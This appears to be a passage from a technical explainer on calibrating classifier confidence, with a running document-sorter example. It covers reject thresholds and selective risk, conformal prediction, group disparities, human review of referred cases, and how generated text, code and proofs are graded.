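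Calibration is easier to repair than discrimination. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) states as a formal result that no correction that keeps the scores in the same order can add discrimination. Such a correction can still greatly improve calibration, and the most common one needs just one number.

### Temperature scaling

A 2005 study found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on tasks with two labels. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that this was no longer true of the larger, more accurate networks then in use. They tested networks on image and text datasets, and the ECE was usually between 4% and 10%. The highest ECE was 16.5%, for a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet, a less accurate five-layer network, had an ECE of 4.9% on the same images.

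Guo and colleagues offered an explanation based on the logarithmic score. Even after a large network labels almost all its training cases correctly, it can still improve this score in training by making its probabilities more extreme. They saw signs of this in a variant of the ResNet that skips some layers at random during training. In one phase of its training, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the logarithmic score on those images got worse, so its labels improved at the expense of its probabilities. The researchers did not claim to have proved the cause.

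Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores (logits) by one number, T, before the softmax turns them into probabilities. The developers choose the T that gives the best logarithmic score on labelled cases they kept out of training. Nothing else in the network changes. With T = 2, the document sorter's raw scores of 4, 2, 1, 0 and −1 become 2, 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, and its confidence in "invoice" drops from 0.826 to 0.553. "Invoice" still has the highest score, so the output and the accuracy stay the same.

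Temperature scaling reduced the highest ECE in the study from 16.5% to 1.3%. It also beat several methods that had many more adjustable numbers, and some of those methods fitted the set-aside cases too closely. The results on text were more modest. For a classifier that sorted news articles into 20 categories, the ECE fell from 8.0% to 4.1%, and for one that was already well calibrated, it rose from 0.85% to 0.91%.

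### Newer classifiers

Overconfidence is no longer a safe assumption, though the 2017 finding is still widely cited. According to Hekler and colleagues, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that accuracy and calibration had improved together in a later generation of image classifiers. But when Hekler and colleagues tested six networks on ImageNet, the three newest designs, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident. ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but less well calibrated (an ECE of 0.094 against 0.038).

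Temperature scaling also works in this direction, because a T below 1 makes the probabilities more extreme. With T = 0.5, the sorter's 0.826 would become 0.979. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's to 0.021, so ConvNeXt went from having the higher ECE of the two to having the lower. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) still describes the technique as standard and highly effective.

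Hekler and colleagues did not establish why the newer networks were underconfident, but they suspected the networks' design, their very large pretraining datasets, or their training methods. The ImageNet results also did not hold on four medical image datasets, where ConvNeXt and the much older ResNet were better calibrated than the transformers. A network's age or ImageNet results are therefore poor evidence of how well calibrated it will be on an office's documents, so someone has to measure its calibration on those documents.

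### When the data change

Even a careful measurement of calibration holds only for data like the test data. In the first section's example, ResNet-50 had an average confidence of 0.90 but an accuracy of 62.1% on pages from new sources. Its ECE on those pages was at least 0.279 however the predictions are binned, because the weighted average of the bins' gaps between confidence and accuracy can't be smaller than the overall gap.

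Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on ordinary images and then tested them on distorted copies, using 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. The distortions left the correct labels unchanged but made the networks less accurate. The networks' confidence also fell, but not enough to match the drop in accuracy. Across the distorted versions of ImageNet, the median expected calibration error was 0.102 for a plain ResNet-50 and 0.072 after temperature scaling.

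The developers had chosen T on undistorted images, where it corrected the overconfidence, but it could not correct the additional overconfidence that came with the distortions. In a test on predicting clicks on online advertisements, where the researchers randomly scrambled some of the input data, temperature scaling made calibration worse, raising the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113.

An ensemble did better on the images. Ovadia and colleagues trained ten networks from different random starting points and averaged their probabilities. The networks' predictions tend to differ on unfamiliar images, which lowers the ensemble's confidence. Its median ECE on distorted ImageNet was 0.032. Five networks gave most of the benefit but still took about five times as much computation to run as one.

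Changed data can also make an underconfident network look better calibrated. Confidence tends to rise relative to accuracy when the data change, which partly cancels the newer networks' underconfidence. On the new ImageNet test set that Recht and colleagues built, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer networks in Hekler and colleagues' study and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones. Temperature scaling raised EVA's confidence to suit ordinary images, but this made it overconfident on heavily distorted ones. At the highest distortion strength, EVA's ECE was 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than without it.

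Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, looked for remedies under more realistic changes, such as a new hospital scanner or photographs from another region. They trained 420 models on eight tasks. Classifiers that started from foundation models, large networks already trained on broad collections of data, were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch. For single classifiers, choosing T on a set that included some unrelated pictures of textures, about a tenth as many as the ordinary images, also improved calibration under these changes. But this often worsened calibration on unchanged data, and the texture pictures tended to worsen calibration in ensembles. An office would have to choose between better calibration on familiar pages and better calibration on changed ones before it knows what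 next year's pages will look like.

### When calibration fails within a group

Even when the data haven't changed, confidence scores that are calibrated overall can also be too high or too low for some kinds of input. Suppose the sorter gives a confidence of 0.90 to 1,000 pages, of which 800 are printed and 200 handwritten. It labels 760 of the printed pages and 140 of the handwritten ones correctly, or 900 in all, so it is perfectly calibrated at 0.90. But it is right on 95% of the printed pages and only 70% of the handwritten ones. An office that mostly scans handwritten letters would get far more errors than a confidence of 0.90 implies. Temperature scaling can't fix this if both kinds of page have the same raw scores, because it would adjust them identically.

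*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes predictions that are calibrated for patients in general but not for a small group with a certain medical history. Dawid's weather forecaster can have the same problem. Suppose the forecaster always gives, as the chance of rain, the share of days on which it has rained so far. If that share approaches a fixed value, the forecasts are calibrated in the long run. But if rain tends to follow rain, they are too low for days after a wet day and too high for days after a dry one.

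Dawid allows any choice of days for such a check, as long as it uses only what the forecaster could have known beforehand. If the checker picked only days that turned out dry, even perfect rain forecasts would look too high. Similarly, pages can fairly be grouped by handwriting, which is visible before anyone knows the right label, but not by whether the sorter got them wrong, which depends on that label.

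Multicalibration requires predictions to be calibrated within each of many groups as well as overall. Most methods for checking calibration by group need someone to list the groups first, as *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) points out, so they can miss a group nobody thought of. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that doesn't need a list of protected groups, and reports that hundreds of models in use at Meta include it.

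Checking more groups also takes more labelled cases. If only 20 of the handwritten pages came from one department, an accuracy of 70% on them would have a margin of error of about 20 points, which is too wide to tell whether a confidence of 0.90 is right or badly wrong.

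## Using a threshold to accept, withhold or refer

Even if the sorter's confidence scores are perfectly calibrated, the office still has to decide whether to accept a label with a confidence of 0.90, withhold it, or refer the page to a clerk. The best choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how much the clerk's time costs.

### Setting a threshold from costs

The usual way to weigh errors against rejections comes from early work on machines that read printed characters. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) treated reading a worn or smudged character as a problem in decision theory. Chow gave weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. He returned to the subject in 1970, and researchers now call the result Chow's rule.

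Suppose that a correct label costs nothing, an error costs 1 and a referral costs d. If the label has a probability p of being right, accepting it has an expected cost of

p × 0 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p.

Referring the page incurs a loss of d whatever the right label is. Accepting the label has an expected loss of 1 − p, so it is the better choice when 1 − p is less than d, and the two choices are equally good when 1 − p equals d. The system should therefore answer only when p is at least 1 − d.

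If it costs the office €10 to trace a misfiled page and €0.50 to have a clerk check a page, d is 0.05 and the threshold is 0.95. The page with a confidence of 0.826 goes to the clerk, because accepting its label has an expected cost of €1.74. If the clerk's check costs €2.50, the threshold drops to 0.75 and the office should accept the same label. The same arithmetic applies to tests that deduct points for wrong answers but not for blank ones.

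Chow's rule doesn't need the exact probability. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, if d is 0.2, it doesn't matter whether p is 0.88 or 0.96, since both are above 0.8. Poor calibration therefore costs money only when it moves a page across the threshold, which is more likely when p is close to it. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) reports that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each label. For example, if the sorter is overconfident about letters but not about invoices, the office could require 0.98 for "letter" and 0.95 for "invoice".

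The rule also works when some errors cost more than others. The system then compares the expected cost of each answer with the cost of a referral. Suppose a missed fraud costs the bank €100, blocking an honest payment costs €5 and a manual check costs €2. If the probability of fraud is q, approving the payment costs 100q on average and blocking it costs 5(1 − q). Approving is cheapest when q is below 0.02, blocking is cheapest when q is above 0.60, and referring the payment to a person is cheapest in between. Muric and Minton also propose an upper and a lower threshold, which in this example are derived from the costs.

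### Coverage and selective risk

The harm from an error or a withheld answer is often hard to quantify. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, where both errors and handovers are hard to quantify in this way. They instead use coverage, which is the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk, which is the error rate among those answers.

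Suppose the document sorter mislabels 50 of 1,000 pages. With a certain threshold, it accepts 800 pages, 8 of them with wrong labels, and refers the other 200, which contain the remaining 42 errors. Its coverage is 80%, and its selective risk is 8/800, or 1%, compared with an error rate of 5% without a threshold. The sorter had labeled 158 of the referred pages correctly, so the clerk will mostly confirm its labels. If the clerk makes no mistakes, the 200 referrals prevent 42 errors, which is worthwhile if a referral costs less than 0.21 times as much as an error.

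That calculation only shows that referring 200 pages is better than referring none. Selective risk is an average over all the accepted pages, and the pages just above the threshold usually have a higher error rate than that average. If 5 of the 8 errors in the 800 accepted pages are in the 100 pages with the lowest confidence, the error rate for those 100 is 5%. This is higher than the d of 0.03, so the office should refer them too, even though the selective risk is only 1%.

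An office can fix the cost of a referral, the highest selective risk it will tolerate, or the lowest coverage it will accept. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that all three lead to the same kind of rule, which accepts a case if its expected error is below a threshold and rejects it if the expected error is above. Only the value of the threshold differs. Cases exactly at the threshold may have to be accepted or rejected at random to meet the target. For a risk or coverage target, the scores only have to rank the cases correctly, because the developers can find the threshold from labelled cases. Chow's rule compares the score with a cost, so the score has to be an accurate probability, at least near the threshold.

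### The risk–coverage curve

A risk–coverage curve shows the selective risk at every coverage. To draw it, someone ranks the labelled test cases from most to least confident and calculates the error rate among the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. The sorter's curve passes through a risk of 1% at 80% coverage and ends at 5% at full coverage. If its confidence were useless, the curve would be flat at about 5%. If every wrong label had a lower score than every right one, the risk would be zero up to 95% coverage, then rise as the 50 wrong labels were included. The area under the curve is the average selective risk over all coverages, and researchers often use it to compare confidence scores.

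Two scores for the same classifier can have very different curves. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared the largest softmax probability with a score from Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much its output varies. At 60% coverage on ImageNet, the error rate was 10% with the softmax probability and more than 20% with dropout. On both CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with 10 classes, the two curves were almost the same.

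How many answers must be withheld to reach a low error rate also depends on how hard the task is. The table shows the coverage that Geifman and El-Yaniv reached on test images for several error targets, using the softmax probability. The networks are old, and better classifiers would cover more.

| Target for the error rate among accepted images | CIFAR-10 (VGG-16 network) | CIFAR-100 (VGG-16 network) | ImageNet (ResNet-50) |
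|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 84.7% | 21.3% | 25.9% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 44.5% | 48.8% |
| 10% | no threshold needed | 59.5% | 65.0% |
| 20% | no threshold needed | 77.8% | 86.8% |

For long generated texts, *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) applies the threshold to individual claims and measures coverage by how much information the text keeps.

### A bound on the error rate among accepted cases

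The sorter's selective risk of 1% comes from 8 errors in a sample, so the true rate could be higher. Geifman and El-Yaniv use an exact bound for this. If a system makes k errors in n accepted cases, the bound b is the solution of

Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summed over j from 0 to k.

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. The left side is the probability of seeing k errors or fewer if the true error rate is b. The developers choose a small δ, such as 0.05, so that k errors or fewer would be unlikely if the true rate were as high as b. For 8 errors in 800 pages and a δ of 0.05, b is about 1.8%.

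This holds for a threshold chosen before anyone looked at the labelled pages. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method tries several thresholds on the same pages, so it has to allow for the chance that one does well by luck. It halves the range of possible thresholds at each step, so 1,000 pages need at most ten tries, and it gives each try a tenth of δ. Using 0.005 instead of 0.05 for δ raises the bound for 8 errors in 800 to about 2.3%. To guarantee an error rate of at most 1% with this method, the office would need at least 528 accepted pages with no errors, or a larger labelled sample.

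The method then guarantees that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true error rate among accepted cases is no higher than the target. In the CIFAR-10 test, the researchers set a target of 1% and a δ of 0.001 and chose the threshold using about 5,000 images. On about 5,000 other images, the classifier answered 78.6% of the time, and 0.92% of its answers were wrong.

The correction for trying several thresholds is easy to leave out. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) applies a similar bound to question answering. Its proof requires a list of thresholds fixed in advance, with δ divided by the length of the list. But the paper's algorithm tries every score in the labelled sample as a threshold and uses the full δ each time, which the proof doesn't cover. When the target is too strict, the method usefully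 reports that no threshold qualifies instead of returning the least bad one.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also sets a threshold from labelled cases, but in its usual form the system outputs a set of labels for each case, and the guarantee is about how often the set contains the right one. The most common version is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe step by step. For the document sorter, with 99 labelled pages and a target of at most 10% errors, it works like this:

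1. The office sets aside 99 labelled pages that the developers did not use in training. These are the calibration cases.
2. For each page, it subtracts the probability that the sorter gave to the right label from 1. If the page with the familiar probabilities is an invoice, its score is 1 − 0.826 = 0.174. If it is really a form, its score is 1 − 0.112 = 0.888. A high score means that the sorter was badly wrong.
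3. It sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest and takes number (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90 as the cut-off. If the product is not a whole number, it rounds up.
4. For each new page, the sorter outputs every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.60, the sorter includes in its set every label with a probability of at least 0.40. The page above gets the set {invoice}, and a page with 0.48 for "letter" and 0.45 for "memo" gets both labels. With a less accurate sorter, the 90th smallest score might be 0.90. The first page would then get {invoice, form}, because the probability for "form" is 0.112, which is above 0.10.

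An argument about ranks explains why this works. The right label of the new page also has a score, although nobody knows it yet, which makes 100 scores when added to the 99 calibration scores. If the new page comes from the same source as the 99 others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 (leaving ties aside). It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. In exactly those cases it is no higher than the cut-off, so the set contains the right label.

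The argument assumes only that the 100 pages are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them would have been equally likely. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that the guarantee does not depend on the model being correct. A bad model produces larger sets. If the sorter's probabilities were random noise, the sets would still contain the right label 90% of the time, but only because they would contain nearly all the labels. Very small calibration samples also make the sets larger. With 8 calibration pages, the cut-off should be the 9th smallest score, but there are only 8, so the cut-off is infinite and every set contains all five labels. A 10% target needs at least 9 calibration pages, and a 1% target needs at least 99.

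### What the guarantee covers

In papers on conformal prediction, "coverage" means the share of prediction sets that contain the right label, not how often a system answers. The two are easy to confuse when an office accepts every page whose set has one label and refers the rest. Suppose 700 of 1,000 pages get a single label, and 84 of those labels are wrong. The other 300 pages get larger sets, 16 of which miss the right label. Then 900 of the 1,000 sets contain the right label, as promised, but the error rate among the accepted pages is 84/700, or 12%. An office that wants to limit errors among accepted pages needs a bound on selective risk, such as Geifman and El-Yaniv's. Dong and Shinnou give this as their reason for not using prediction sets.

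The 90% is also an average over possible samples of calibration pages, but an office has only one sample, which may be unrepresentative. Angelopoulos and Bates give the exact distribution of the true rate for a given sample size. With 99 pages, its standard deviation is 3 percentage points, so the office's true rate will usually be between 83% and 95%. With 1,000 pages, it will typically be between 88% and 92%. Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound accounts for this risk, because its δ is the chance that the office's own sample was misleading.

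Neither guarantee applies to a single output. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, found that applied papers sometimes present conformal prediction as a "personalized" or "individualized" measure of uncertainty. They compare this with the common mistake of believing that a particular 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value. A blurred page and a clean one can get the same single-label set, though the label is far more likely to be wrong for the blurred page. Mathematicians have shown that no method can provide a 90% guarantee for every individual kind of input without assumptions about the data.

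The guarantee can also fail for a whole group. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. If the sets always contain the right answer for group A and never for group B, the overall rate is exactly 90%. When the groups are known in advance, the solution is to run the procedure separately on each. The office would collect calibration pages for printed and for handwritten text and set a separate cut-off for each, so that both have their own 90% guarantee. It needs enough labelled pages of both kinds, since 99 handwritten pages again leave a standard deviation of 3 points.

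The last condition is that new cases resemble the calibration cases. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a system for diagnosing diseases from MRI scans that is calibrated on equal numbers of infants and adults, but 95% of the patients in use are adults. If the prediction sets miss the disease for 2% of infants and 18% of adults, the average miss rate is 10% in calibration but 17.2% in use. Developers who know the proportions in use can correct for the difference by giving each adult in the calibration data a weight of 1.9 (95% divided by 50%) and each infant a weight of 0.1. This restores the guarantee if scans still relate to diseases in the same way.

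Offices rarely know so precisely how their documents will change. For slow drift, Angelopoulos and Bates suggest giving recent cases more weight, or using only the latest ones (a moving window). They tested a moving window on weather data in which conditions changed abruptly at one point, and the method recovered quickly. With either method, though, the formal guarantee depends on how much each old case differs from the new one, which nobody can measure in practice. Using fewer cases also makes the cut-off less stable.

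### When a threshold widens the gaps between groups

A threshold should help most where a classifier is least accurate, if the classifier is also least confident there. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five datasets of photographs, chest X-rays and texts, in each of which earlier research had found that classifiers rely on a misleading clue. They grouped the cases by the right label and by whether the clue was present, then measured each group's accuracy as they raised the threshold.

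As the threshold rose, average accuracy improved on all five datasets. Accuracy in the worst group fell in CelebA, where the task is to recognise hair colour and the misleading clue is gender. In three other datasets it rose at some thresholds and fell at others. The worst group improved steadily only in MultiNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. Its accuracy there rose from 65% when the classifier answered every case to 75% when it answered half. The second-worst group went from 77% to 95% over the same range, so the gap between the two groups grew from 12 points to 20.

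Accuracy can fall when a threshold is applied because a classifier that relies on a misleading clue is often confident and wrong. Doctors commonly treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, and a classifier can learn to look for the tube. It then tends to miss patients with fluid but no tube, who may not have been treated yet. In an invented example of 100 such patients, the classifier is right about 40 and confident in 20 of those cases. It is wrong about the other 60 and confident in 45 of them. Its accuracy is 40% without a threshold, and 20/65, or 31%, with a threshold that accepts only its confident answers.

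Jones and colleagues tested whether the gap between groups widened simply because the classifiers were already worse on some groups. They built a comparison that kept the same numbers of right and wrong answers at each threshold but drew them at random from all groups. The real classifiers did substantially worse than this comparison on the worst group, so abstaining at random with respect to group would have been fairer than abstaining by confidence.

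Jones and colleagues also trained classifiers with a method that aims for similar accuracy in every group. For these classifiers, a higher threshold improved accuracy in all the groups. The method requires group labels for the training data, which developers don't always have. Checking only the average risk–coverage curve would miss the problem, because the average improved every time.

### The people who receive the referred cases

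A threshold sends some of the work to people. If the office gets 20,000 pages a month and the sorter refers 20% of them, the clerks receive 4,000. At 67 seconds a page, the pace of Northcutt and colleagues' experts, those take about 74 hours. If the clerks only have time for 2,000 pages, the office has to lower the threshold until coverage reaches 90%, even if the error rate rises. Referrals can also jump without warning when a new kind of document lowers the sorter's confidence.

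The selective risk covers only the accepted pages, so it differs from the error rate of the whole process. In the example, the 16,000 accepted pages contain 160 errors and the 4,000 referred pages contain 840. If the clerks correct 90% of the 840, the office ends up with 244 wrong labels, or 1.2% of all pages. If they correct only half, it ends up with 580, or 2.9%. Both results assume that the clerks never change a right label to a wrong one.

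The threshold should also account for clerks' mistakes. Suppose again that an error costs €10 and a clerk's check costs €0.50, but the clerk leaves 8% of referred pages with a wrong label. A referral then costs €0.50 plus an expected €0.80, so d is 0.13 and the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.87. A page that the sorter has a 90% chance of labelling correctly is no longer worth referring. The clerk's error rate should be measured on referred pages, because they tend to be harder than the rest.

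Clerks may also accept the sorter's suggestion without properly checking it, which psychologists call automation bias. This is more likely when suggestions are nearly always right, as they were for the images that the surface-defect system referred. Volkov and colleagues' annotators gave way to a language model, at least in part, only about half the time. But they had already given their own answers, so the result may not apply to a clerk who sees the suggestion first. The figure also doesn't measure how often they were right to give way.

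An office can measure how much clerks defer to suggestions by mixing in pages whose right labels it knows, some with wrong suggestions and others with none. If clerks label 95% of the pages correctly on their own but only 80% when the suggestion is wrong, the wrong suggestions are causing errors on about 15% of such pages. It would then make sense to hide the suggestion until the clerk has chosen a label, although this would slow the work.

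The office could also show a prediction set. Hullman and colleagues discuss a doctor who assesses photographs of skin conditions online with little time for each patient. A set of two or three diagnoses might alert her to one she would otherwise have missed. But the set doesn't show how likely each diagnosis is. Probabilities of 0.85 and 0.12 can produce the same two-item set as probabilities of 0.49 and 0.48, and a doctor might well act differently in the two cases. With calibrated probabilities, she could weigh the risks herself. According to Hullman and colleagues, earlier work found that prediction sets are the best aid for someone who wants to limit the worst possible outcome, but not every decision calls for that much caution. They concluded that there was still no clear account of how these sets affect human decisions.

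Hullman and colleagues also object to judging reviewers by how often their final decisions are correct, the usual measure in research on AI-assisted decisions. A doctor may act on the most likely diagnosis given everything visible in the photograph and still be wrong. She may also be right to test for melanoma when psoriasis is more likely, because missing a melanoma does far more harm than an unnecessary test. The usual measure would count each test that finds no melanoma as an incorrect decision.

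## Comparing generated text with a reference answer

Testing a threshold requires outputs already marked right or wrong. A program can mark the document sorter's labels by checking whether they match the reference, but this check is unreliable for generated text. Most answers can be worded in many ways, so a right answer may look nothing like the reference. Many questions also have several right answers. If a question asks for a city on the Danube and the reference is "Vienna", "Budapest" is right but doesn't match.

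### Exact match

Exact match counts an answer as right only if it matches the reference character for character. If the reference for where Maria Lund studied is "University of Oslo", then "Oslo University" and "She studied in Oslo" both fail. Evaluators usually convert both texts to lowercase and remove punctuation and articles before comparing them. "The University of Oslo." then passes, but the other two answers still fail. Evaluators can add accepted variants to the reference, but someone has to think of them in advance.

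A looser rule accepts any answer that contains the reference. If the reference is "University of Oslo", the rule accepts "She graduated from the University of Oslo", but also "She never attended the University of Oslo" and "Either the University of Oslo or the University of Bergen".

Exact match can also rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one if its wording matches the reference more often. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly but words 30 of those answers differently from the reference. Another answers only 60 correctly but uses the reference wording for 58 of them. The first scores 50% and the second 58%.

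Evaluators can avoid this if they can prescribe the form of the answer. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a model has to submit a short Python function that returns its answer as a specified type, such as an integer. One model may write 1024 and another 2**10, but both functions return the same number, which a program can compare with the reference. This works because the answer to each problem is a number or another mathematical object, which is true of few of the questions people ask a chatbot.

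### Counting shared words

Translations and summaries almost never match a reference exactly, so researchers created scores that give partial credit for shared words. BLEU, which IBM researchers published in 2002 for machine translation, measures how much of the output also appears in the reference. ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004 for summaries, mainly measures how much of the reference also appears in the output.

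The simplest version, ROUGE-1, counts the single words that the output shares with the reference. Researchers often report it as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, as in the example of the bank's fraud detector. Take the reference "the drug is safe for children" and the output "the drug is not safe for children". All six words of the reference appear in the output, so recall is 1. Six of the output's seven words appear in the reference, so precision is 0.86, and the F1 score is 0.92. The paraphrase "children can take this medicine safely" is correct, but it shares only the word "children" with the reference, so its F1 score is 0.17.

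BLEU also counts longer runs of words:

BLEU = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

p₁ is the share of the output's single words that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the same share for runs of two words, and so on up to four. The factor b lowers the score of outputs that are shorter than the reference and is otherwise 1. Every run of four words in the short false sentence above contains "not", so none occurs in the reference, and p₄ and the whole score are zero. But if all three sentences begin with "the agency said in March that", the false sentence has shares of 12/13, 10/12, 8/11 and 6/10, and its BLEU score is 0.76, compared with 0.43 for the correct paraphrase.

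Both scores count "not" as one word among many, although it reverses the meaning. BLEU was designed to compare translation systems over many sentences, which is a reasonable use because differences in wording partly average out and a missing or extra "not" is rare. But neither score can establish whether a particular sentence is true.

### Questions with one short answer

Evaluators can also use only questions that are easy to mark. OpenAI's SimpleQA, released in 2024, contains 4,326 short factual questions, each of which had to have a single, indisputable answer that would not change over time. "Where did Maria Lund study?" would be a poor choice, because "Oslo", "Norway" and "the University of Oslo" all answer it, and she may also have studied somewhere else. "Which university awarded Maria Lund her doctorate?" is better. A language model compares each answer with the reference and marks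 it as correct, incorrect or not attempted, which lets evaluators penalise a wrong answer more than a missing one.

This makes it possible to use a single reference answer again, but only by leaving out most of what people use language models for. A model that correctly names the university may still invent a prize when it writes Lund's biography, because it then has to choose which facts to state. SimpleQA doesn't test explanations, advice, summaries of a given document, or answers to questions on which experts disagree. Its score also isn't an error rate for ordinary factual questions, because the question writers looked for questions that GPT-4, a leading model at the time, sometimes got wrong.

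### Model graders

SimpleQA uses a language model, called a model grader, to mark answers. The grader receives the question, the reference and the answer, along with instructions on what to accept. It can usually recognise "Oslo University" as a match without a list of variants, and it can apply the same instructions to thousands of answers overnight. Without a reference, it has to rely on what it learned about Maria Lund in training, which may include the same error it is supposed to catch.

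A grader can reject right answers or accept wrong ones. To find out how often it makes each error, people have to grade a sample of the same answers themselves. The error rates depend on the subject, the instructions and the model that wrote the answers, so a rate from one test may not hold for another.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) gives an idea of how far model-based judgements can differ from people's, although it judged test problems rather than answers. Software agents based on OpenAI's Codex examined 286 programming problems that an automatic filter had flagged as possibly faulty, and a researcher made the final decision on each. Five experienced engineers also reviewed every problem. The agent review found 200 broken problems and the engineers found 249. If the engineers were right, the agent review missed at least 49, or about a fifth.

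The engineers and the agent review differed most over tests that were too lenient. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the whole collection, and the agent review did so in 4.1%. The agents could run code and inspect files, and they went over each problem several times. A grader that reads a short answer once has an easier task but much less information, so the miss rate of a fifth may not apply to it.

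### Correcting for the grader's errors

If the two error rates are known, it is possible to correct the score. Let a be the true accuracy, s the share of right answers that the grader accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The grader then reports an accuracy of

m = s × a + f × (1 − a), and so a = (m − f) / (s − f).

The correction for wrong labels in a two-label test is a special case, with s = 1 − e and f = e. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test.

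Suppose a grader accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The table shows what it reports for models of different accuracy.

| True accuracy | Right answers accepted (share of all answers) | Wrong answers accepted (share of all answers) | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.75% | 9.5% | 14.25% |
| 30% | 28.5% | 7% | 35.5% |
| 60% | 57% | 4% | 61% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 1% | 86.5% |

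When the true accuracy is 60%, the grader's estimate is 61%, but it is this close only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. The grader wrongly rejects 3% of all answers and wrongly accepts 4%. When the true accuracy is 5%, the estimate is almost three times too high, and two thirds of the answers the grader accepts are wrong. Right answers are then so rare that wrong acceptances outnumber them, just as false alarms outnumbered real fraud at the bank. This bias is therefore worst on very hard tests.

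The correction turns 61% back into 60% and 14.25% back into 5%, but it depends on accurate error rates. Suppose people checked 80 wrong answers and found that the grader had accepted 8 of them. The estimate of f is then 10%, with a margin of error of almost 7 points. If f is really 6%, the corrected accuracies are 61.8% and 9.3%. If it is 14%, they are 58.0% and 0.3%. The error in f changes the first result only slightly, but a model that scored 14.25% could be solving almost none of the problems or nearly a tenth of them.

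The grader may also be more lenient towards one model than another. Suppose model A is right 60% of the time and has a reported accuracy of 61%. Model B is right 55% of the time, but its wrong answers are more persuasive, and the grader accepts 25% of them. Model B's reported accuracy is 63.5%, so it ranks first. Grading more answers would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Evaluators have to measure the grader's error rates separately for each model.

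### Running the code

Comparing the text of a generated computer program with a reference program is of little use, because two programs can look completely different and do the same thing. Developers instead run the code with unit tests, small checks that give it particular inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. For example, a sorting program should turn the list 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3.

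A test checks only what its author wrote into it. A program that always returns 1, 2, 3 passes the sorting test without sorting anything. *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses two standard collections of programming problems. HumanEval has 5 to 10 tests for each problem, and MBPP has three. If a program fails on a random tenth of all possible inputs, it has a 73% chance of passing three randomly chosen tests and a 35% chance of passing ten. Good testers look for awkward inputs, such as an empty list, instead of choosing at random. They therefore catch more errors than this calculation suggests, but only the kinds they thought of.

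New programming tasks usually come without tests, so Zhou and colleagues had the language model write tests along with the code. Some were faulty. In one example, the task is to compute the n-th Fibonacci number, but one test uses a negative n, which the task doesn't define. One correct program stops with an error message, another returns 0, and a third calls itself until it crashes. The researchers removed tests on which many programs failed or gave very different results, so that faulty tests wouldn't make correct programs look inconsistent. This can also remove valid tests of difficult cases, because many programs may fail those too.

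### Proofs that a computer can check

A mathematical proof is long, free-form text, and a proof of a new result has no reference to be compared with. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes an attempt at ten research-level problems and notes that such proofs, unlike short-answer mathematics, are hard to verify without expert review. Few experts can do this review, and they work slowly compared with a model that can write hundreds of proofs.

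Formal proofs can reduce this work. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics as code, the author states the theorem formally and then proves it in steps small enough for a computer to check. If the program accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. This assumes that the author has added no axioms and has not used the keyword "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof.

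OpenAI tried this on a large scale in October 2026. It posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026). OpenAI conceded that some of the others could contain errors. Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician, expected most of the results to turn out correct or fixable but worried about the proofs without Lean verification.

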